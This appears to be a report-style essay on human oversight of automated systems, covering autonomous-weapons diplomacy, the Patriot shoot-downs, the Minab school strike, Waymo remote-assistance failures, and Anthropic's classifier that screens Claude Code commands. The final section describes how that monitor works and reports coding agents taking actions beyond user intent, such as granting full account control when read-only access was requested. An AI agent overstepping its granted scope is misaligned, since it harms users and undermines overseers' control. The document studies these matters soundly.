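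The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers such weapons. The conference gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer referred to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

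### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Both sides of this argument can learn from Patriot, an American air defence system that detects and classifies approaching objects and fires missiles at them. In its automatic mode it can fire without a further command, while its crew watches and can intervene. The Dutch councils classed it as a weapon with a person on the loop, and warned that supervisors might not have time to stop a mistaken attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

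On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic identification request. The battery's crew, believing they were defending themselves, fired and killed both airmen.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation, which found that the software's criteria for recognising this kind of missile were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world and not just the threats in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could see less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

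The crew had about one minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have prevented the attack, probably just by waiting a little longer. But they could not have known that, and waiting would have been a mistake if the target had been a real missile.

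On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the software mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer's order was a positive human action, but the officer did not intend it to start an attack. Article 36's requirement therefore also needs to say that the person must know what the action will do.

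In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had performed well against missiles, with eight successful interceptions and a ninth that probably succeeded. It also found failures in electronic identification, in sharing information about air traffic, and in how crews operated the system. The Army had trained crews to trust the largely automatic software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, missiles were few and friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

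The record looks much worse when measured by engagement than by flight. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But the nine missile interceptions and the two aircraft losses make 11 engagements, of which 18% were attacks on friendly forces. The rate per engagement is a better guide to how far a crew should have trusted the system when it identified a target, and it supports the board's call for more operator involvement.

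John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent years studying why crews had trusted Patriot so readily. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed the Army for automating tasks without enough thought about how this would affect the people left supervising them. Training relied on routine drills, which taught crews to follow procedures but gave them little expertise in judging an ambiguous track. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem in the laboratory experiments, but a Patriot crew might also have to overrule a system they believed was about to save their lives.

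Hawley does not think that adding a human supervisor alone solves the problem. He traces the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders. The Dutch councils are therefore right that decisions in the wider loop largely determine whether people control a weapon. But those decisions had left crews poorly prepared to notice a mistake, and once the software had misclassified the aircraft, the planners could do nothing about it. In this case, good decisions in the governance layer would have returned more control to the operators, at least while missile attacks were rare.

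### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The case concerns software that helped people choose and plan strikes. It differs from the Patriot shoot-downs because nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon chose the target.

There is no serious doubt that the school was destroyed and many people were killed, though counts of the dead vary. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 people killed, most of them students. On 7 March, President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was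 responsible. The next day, ProPublica reports, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school.

The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes in the campaign. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the program cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

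Explanations of the mistake come mainly from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. According to Futurism, satellite images examined by the Times show that the school was fenced off from a neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016. Semafor adds that the school appeared in public information and that its new walls and separate entrance were visible in satellite images. According to a headline in The Decoder, the military had missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

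Reports differ over how much to blame AI. Semafor's sources blame people, and officials told the Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the military had selected the target. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal review, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's account, but its headline goes further than that account. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts are compatible, since old data could have produced the recommendation and people who relied too heavily on the software could then have approved it.

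Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a person makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the public understands the case. Amodei's answer also shows that a supplier may know little about how its model is used once a military customer has built it into a larger system.

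The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, despite demands that Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Outsiders therefore cannot check who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they looked. Even if investigators have traced the decision privately, the accountability test has still not been met publicly nine months after the strike.

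### What a final approval could achieve

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. This does not mean that an approver had only 86 seconds for each, because many people can work at once and armed forces can prepare a fixed target long before a war. If each of *n* targets needs *m* minutes of review and each reviewer works *h* hours, the number of reviewers needed is

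*R* = (*n* × *m*)/(60 × *h*).

The table applies this to 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts. The review times are invented, because the real ones are not public.

| Review per target | Total work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

A large military could find 167 qualified reviewers if it considered the work important enough, so careful review of that many targets is expensive but possible. But a Patriot crew facing a missile that will arrive in a minute has no time for a second opinion, however many people the Army employs.

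More time would not help much if the reviewers only reread the same file. Semafor reports that nothing in the old information on Minab would have given a reviewer much reason to question the target. In the terms of the payments example, *d*, the reader's chance of recognising a fault, could have been close to zero whether the review took two minutes or two hours. A second approver relying on the same old record would not have changed that.

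Comparing recent satellite images with older ones could have exposed the mistake, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for this comparison. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so the people who planned the strike could have learned of it in the wider loop, without rushing anyone at the moment of attack. This distinguishes Minab from the case of the refugees in the valley.

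A specific rule could therefore have done more than a general requirement for human approval. For example, commanders could have barred any strike on a fixed site until someone had checked it against recent images and public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to make a similar check against services such as Google Maps and refer discrepancies to people. Like the rule on new bank details, this would focus people's attention on cases where the records disagree. But it would miss a school that isn't on any map. Commanders under pressure could also lower the standard, as Citigroup's staff did when they raised a trading threshold and left it there.

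Final approval is still useful for catching late changes, such as the arrival of civilians, if the approver has current information and the authority to refuse. Without those, the approver is mainly someone to blame. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to discover the school. Calling the strike "human error" could make the approver a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for people who had neglected the database for years.

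People in the governance layer also have to learn from past attacks. The Dutch councils regard checking the effects of an attack as part of control. CNN reported in July, in a story carried by KEYT, that an initial assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, but that nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A separate investigation was under way. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. If the databases held similarly outdated records for other sites, each day without a correction put more of those sites at risk.

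## Robotaxis: a few remote staff for a whole fleet

A car in traffic may have to brake within a second, whereas someone reviewing a fixed military target can take hours. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore leaves all the driving to software and employs a small remote staff to respond to queries from the software. It has about 43 cars for every remote worker on duty, which is within the range McKinsey reports for people supervising AI agents. Waymo has had problems in public several times.

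### Who decides what

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a question to a remote assistant when its software flags uncertainty about how to proceed. The software can then use the assistant's advice or reject it. Assistants do not steer the cars, and they do not watch them between questions. They are on the loop only in that they answer requests, so they have little chance of noticing a mistake that the software has not flagged.

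As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include a US team that handles crashes and coordinates with emergency services, so fewer were free for ordinary questions. They also had fewer than 3,000 cars to cover at once, because some are always parked or charging.

Waymo's managers work in the governance layer. They approve new software, choose which roads the cars use and can suspend the service. State regulators limit their choices. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and sets the permitted areas, which it enlarged in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The California Public Utilities Commission oversees the passenger service. San Francisco has no power to regulate robotaxis, although its police and firefighters deal with them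 every day.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says all seven refused to disclose how often staff step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 people are busy all day or mostly waiting. Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. These staff make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's remote staff can give advice and also drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

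Markey's office also compared latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the person. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with Waymo reporting 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The office worries that staff may be looking at an outdated scene, and it cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But it found no research on how much delay is safe when staff only give advice. Latency also doesn't include the time a car spends waiting for somebody to become free. A delay of a quarter of a second matters if a person is steering, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers 11 feet in that time, but a car that has stopped to wait for advice is affected far more by a queue of several minutes.

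### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation also spiked, and staff could not keep up. Cars waited for answers at intersections, and traffic built up behind them.

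Waymo later told regulators that its cars had stopped 1,593 times in the affected area. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

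Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems, but it did so only that evening. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's managers said they did not cancel trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. They had also relied on the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back, which were too optimistic.

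Both reasons are understandable, and passengers would not have wanted to be left on a dark street. But the managers were weighing their own riders against people they could not see, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. City officials did know about those people. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. But for much of the day, her staff and Waymo, which had the power to stop the fleet, could not reach each other. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's executives directly.

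The confirmation checks were a policy made in the governance layer. Waymo introduced them as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, but nobody adapted them in time for a much larger fleet. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer questions. This reduces the staff's workload by removing some human checks. It may also remove some protection, depending on how often a person used to catch a mistake at a dark signal, but Waymo keeps its figures on remote help private.

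### How the queue grows

Suppose that each of 70 staff answers one request a minute, so that together they clear 70. These rates are invented, because the real ones are secret. If *λ* requests arrive each minute, *c* people are on duty and each answers *m* requests a minute, the number of cars waiting after *t* minutes is

*Q* = (*λ* − *cm*) × *t*,

as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff answer in order of arrival, the last car in the queue then waits *Q*/(*cm*) minutes. At 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait almost nine minutes.

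| Response to 100 requests a minute (invented figures) | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| 20 more people on duty from the start | 200 | 2.2 minutes |
| Managers halve the requests after five minutes by taking cars off the road | 0, after a peak of 150 | about 2 minutes at the peak |
| Software asks 40% fewer questions | 0 | no lasting queue |

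The third row is Koopman's advice, and the fourth is roughly what Waymo did afterwards. Both work better than hiring 20 people, because a queue grows until requests fall below the rate at which staff can answer them. For the same reason, a late response leaves a backlog that outlasts the surge. If the surge ended after 20 minutes and requests dropped to 30 a minute, staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting cars.

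The formula probably exaggerates the queue in San Francisco, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and 600 cars would be about three-quarters of all those that entered the blackout area that day. But the formula also leaves out the fact that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The car at the back of such a line can't move until the one at the front does, so staff who take requests in order of arrival may waste much of their time. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he thinks they can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Waymo told the city that it has since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

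### Why enough staff on an ordinary day are too few in a blackout

If each of 3,000 cars sends staff a question once every 100 minutes, again an invented figure, staff receive 30 a minute on average. Suppose the cars get into difficulty independently, one because of a badly parked lorry and another because of a burst water main across town. The number of questions per minute then has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5, and almost always stays between 15 and 45. A manager who looked at months of such data might conclude that Waymo needs fewer than 70 people.

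Requests for help are not independent during a blackout, because it makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Requests need to rise only a little more than threefold to reach the 100 a minute in the example. Data from ordinary days don't show this risk, however many months a company collects.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows how far the demand for help in an emergency could exceed what remote staff can handle. He assumes that software does all the driving in the United States, that each car needs help once every 397 hours, and that each case takes five minutes. He then applies the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to estimate how likely a caller is to wait, given the number of staff and the average volume and length of calls. He finds that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But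 about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If an emergency stopped them all, the entire national workforce could help only about one in eight at once.

Companies could instead hire enough operators to handle a surge in requests. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote operators for a taxi fleet when requests come in groups, using data from New York taxis and from Waymo's former competitor Cruise. In its model, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need no more operators than cars even if requests arrived 500 at a time. That upper limit is reassuring, but a company that employed close to one operator per car would lose most of what it saves by not paying drivers.

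Spreading the fleet over many cities helps with local emergencies, since staff who normally serve Phoenix can switch to San Francisco. It does not help with a faulty software release, which can reach every city within days.

The size of the queue would matter much less if waiting cars did no harm. Companies say that a car that loses contact with its remote staff will reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. Smith has argued for years that the industry's technical standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. If a car pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a person must be ready to take over. Where a robotaxi stops therefore determines whether it counts as one of Bainbridge's processes that can shut down simply.

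Koopman also said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. California has since gone some way towards this. According to Sierra Daily News, new state rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to robotaxis electronically, and any car already inside must leave. This gives some control to the people who first know that something is wrong. But a car stuck at an intersection waiting for an answer cannot leave when ordered, so this power will work best if officials use it before a queue forms.

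### A wrong answer in Austin

In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car's question reached a person quickly, but the person gave the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. The Waymo car, which had no passengers and was coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

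Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was not overseas, so overseas staffing was not the cause. A slow connection also seems unlikely, since the bus was still showing its signals when the car moved off. The investigators have not yet explained what the assistant saw or why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant might have had a poor view of the bus or been careless.

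The incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can reject advice that contradicts facts it has already established, such as advice to drive into a wall. But it sends a question when it has not established the facts, so it has the least basis for rejecting advice when it most depends on it. A second assistant, or a rule that a car stays put whenever a vehicle might be a school bus, would have given better protection here, though cars would sometimes have waited needlessly behind parked buses.

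Austin's schools had been reporting since the start of the school year that Waymo cars were passing stopped school buses, and the earlier incidents had a different cause. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traced them to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Cars that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to make room for it.

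Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the fault in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had corrected software by 17 November, 56 days after the first case. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime. One correction removed a fault that a single release had put into thousands of cars, much as supporters of governing from above would expect. The correction could not prevent the January incident, because that time the car stopped, stayed where it was and sent a question to remote staff.

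Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, one Waymo car and five driven by people. The assistant in Michigan is still an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone, as the only named link between a vague question on a screen and a car driving past children. Someone else at Waymo wrote the question, decided that one reply was enough and chose how the software would treat it.

### Construction zones on freeways

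Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company later offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The dates below come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), where Waymo reported the first two groups of incidents, and from Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

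| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents, and then restricted freeway driving until it had new precautions in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
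| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software, and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June |
| Late July | Passengers began to get freeway rides again |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
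| 11 November | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo had paused freeway rides in all its other markets too |

The pattern lasted 214 days, from the first reported incident to the order. Waymo's cars were off the freeways for part of that time, and the DMV acted within six days of the November incidents. The company also noticed the problems quickly. Its committee met the day after the second group of incidents in Phoenix, and again the day after those in the Bay Area. Its managers therefore do well on awareness, and they could withdraw the cars whenever they chose, but they twice misjudged when it was safe to return to the freeways.

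This is a harder decision than stopping. Waymo could test its new software against the zones that had caused trouble in April and May, but every construction zone has a different layout of cones, signs and vehicles. The update may well have made the error rarer, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without knowing how many zones the cars handled correctly between July and November. Waymo used to decide for itself when the evidence was good enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will now stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

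Remote staff seem to have had little to do with the spring incidents. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. As in the payments example, a remote assistant sees only the cases that the software flags as doubtful. If the software does not detect that a lane is closed, it does not request help, so *s*, the share of such mistakes that reaches a person, is close to zero. More or better-trained staff would make no difference. Waymo's remedy included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that have already entered a freeway construction zone, which implies that assistants could do less before. The DMV's explanation of its November order describes what the cars did on the road but not whether any of them requested help.

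People at the scene noticed the problem at once. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, a passenger named Slade said his car drove through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it and someone shouted, "Stop Waymo." A taxi driver would have heard the shout, but neither the passenger nor the officer had any immediate way to make this car respond.

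Barring the cars from freeways is a crude but effective solution to this problem. The restriction works like a hard limit on a trader's orders, because the software only has to identify which road the car is on, not detect the danger. But it also blocks every freeway journey that would have gone well.

### Crash rates and control

Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance, according to the company. Its comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and uses the record of people driving in the same areas.

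| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, there would have been about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had about 180, regardless of who was at fault. The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

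The comparison comes from the company, though peer-reviewed journals have published the method and other researchers can download the data. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with fewer safety features. A sober taxi driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to versions that no longer exist. The school bus fault, for example, appeared across the fleet with a single release. Still, none of these reservations comes close to explaining a gap this large.

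The figures are strong evidence that less human control can mean less harm. Drivers control their cars far more closely than anyone at Waymo controls its fleet, but some of them drive drunk or look at their phones. Extra human involvement does not always help. The cars in San Francisco blocked the streets partly because the software was requesting permission from staff, and the car in Austin was safely stopped until a person advised it. But these incidents happened on two days out of a great many, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often remote staff have prevented an accident.

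Crash rates don't measure whether people still control the fleet. A fleet could have an excellent record for years even if nobody could clear it off the streets after an earthquake. The rates also count only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, so they leave out the school bus and the ambulance that waited 40 minutes. Riders may reasonably care most about the crash rate, but a fire chief has more reason to care whether someone at Waymo will answer the phone.

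The human figures in the comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison cannot settle the dispute with the DMV. Waymo points out that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV still called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because people were working behind the cones.

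## Coding agents: from approving each command to setting rules

Waymo does not publish how often its remote staff catch a mistake, so outsiders cannot compare their judgement with the software's. Anthropic has published such a comparison for coding agents, which write and change software by running commands on a computer. These commands range from reading a file to deleting a database. In Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, a person can approve each command before it runs, or an automated check can allow or block it under rules people set beforehand. Approving commands puts the person in the loop, while setting rules mostly puts them over it. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its plans.

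### Two ways to supervise Claude Code

Until then, new users had to approve a permission prompt each time the agent was about to run a command or change a file. Many users had stopped approving each command before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let almost anything run, such as one that allowed any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

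The automated check, called auto mode, treats actions differently according to how much damage they could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading and searching files needs no approval. Neither does editing files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether the action may go ahead. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. This second step reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot lead it to approve a bad command.

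When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

Users can specify which servers and code repositories the check should trust, what it should block and what exceptions it should make. The product comes with more than 20 blocking rules, including ones against mass deletions and against searching a computer for passwords or keys the agent could use. But Anthropic writes the instructions for working out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it, and these are the same for every customer.

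This check has to interpret what the user meant, while a trading firm's hard limit only has to compare an order with a number. When someone at Anthropic told the agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full control over the account. The check blocked the command because the role went far beyond the request, a mismatch that a limit on size would not have caught.

### The command-approval study

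To compare the check with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work in a coding environment built for the test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

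The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, but it allowed six that they rejected.

| Dangerous commands | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

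A cautious company might want to keep the person as well as the check. In this experiment, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone. Somebody would have had to read every prompt to stop those six extra commands. The testers were also worse at judging the commands that the check missed, rejecting 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

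If the check stops a share *a* of dangerous commands, and people stop a share *h* of those it lets through, the combined share is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

With *h* at 5%, reviewers add about half a percentage point to the combined rate. A reviewer who caught half of the check's misses would raise that rate to 94.5% and halve the number of dangerous commands that got through. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against adding a reviewer who clicks through prompts, but not against adding a careful one.

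People also did worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's warning that repeated approval requests tire people out, a problem often called approval fatigue. If these rates are used as *d* in the payments example, the expected number of dangerous commands up to and including the first one caught rises from about six to 20. Both rates are lower than that of the invented tired clerks, who recognised one fault in five.

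But fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because people approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or did not read them. They may also not have cared what happened in a test environment. This is the main weakness of the study's design, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a careless approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own customers' data was at risk would probably read more carefully.

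In other ways, the task was easier than real work, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes often look like a sensible next step. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

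The check does somewhat worse on real mistakes by agents. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions from its employees' sessions, each of which went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

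Some of those 52 actions were discovered because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects catch some mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, but calls it a substantial improvement for someone who had switched the prompts off.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a business's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

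This comparison comes from real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to one arrangement or the other, so they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Some harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that ran without anyone seeing them because a user's broad rules allowed them.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind of session. If its systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because blocked commands make flagging more likely, the rate of serious harm among all sessions would be the same in both modes. If they flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

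### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands. If people judge plans better than commands, that would strongly support having them set rules instead of approving each command. Approving a plan is close to setting a goal and its limits, and it requires far fewer decisions than approving every command.

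A rejection rate cannot show this by itself, because people also reject plans that contain no mistake. Let *f* be the share of plans with a serious fault, *d* the chance that the user recognises the fault, and *p* the chance that the user rejects a plan for some other reason, such as preferring a different tool. The rejection rate is then

*R* = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f* × *d*) × *p*.

Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault. Users who recognise every fault and reject 32% of the other plans would reject 39% of plans overall. Users who recognise no faults and reject 39% of plans on preference alone would have the same rejection rate.

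Preference must explain part of the gap, because people have opinions about the choices in a plan, but there is nothing to dispute in a command that lists the files in a folder. Most commands are also harmless, so even perfect reviewers would reject few of them. Still, someone who rejects two plans in five is not approving by habit, so people do seem to pay more attention to plans. Anthropic could measure their judgement by repeating its experiment with plans, for example by planting a step that deletes old customer records before anyone has checked the new copies.

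Even someone who reviews plans very well would not see what the agent decides later. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

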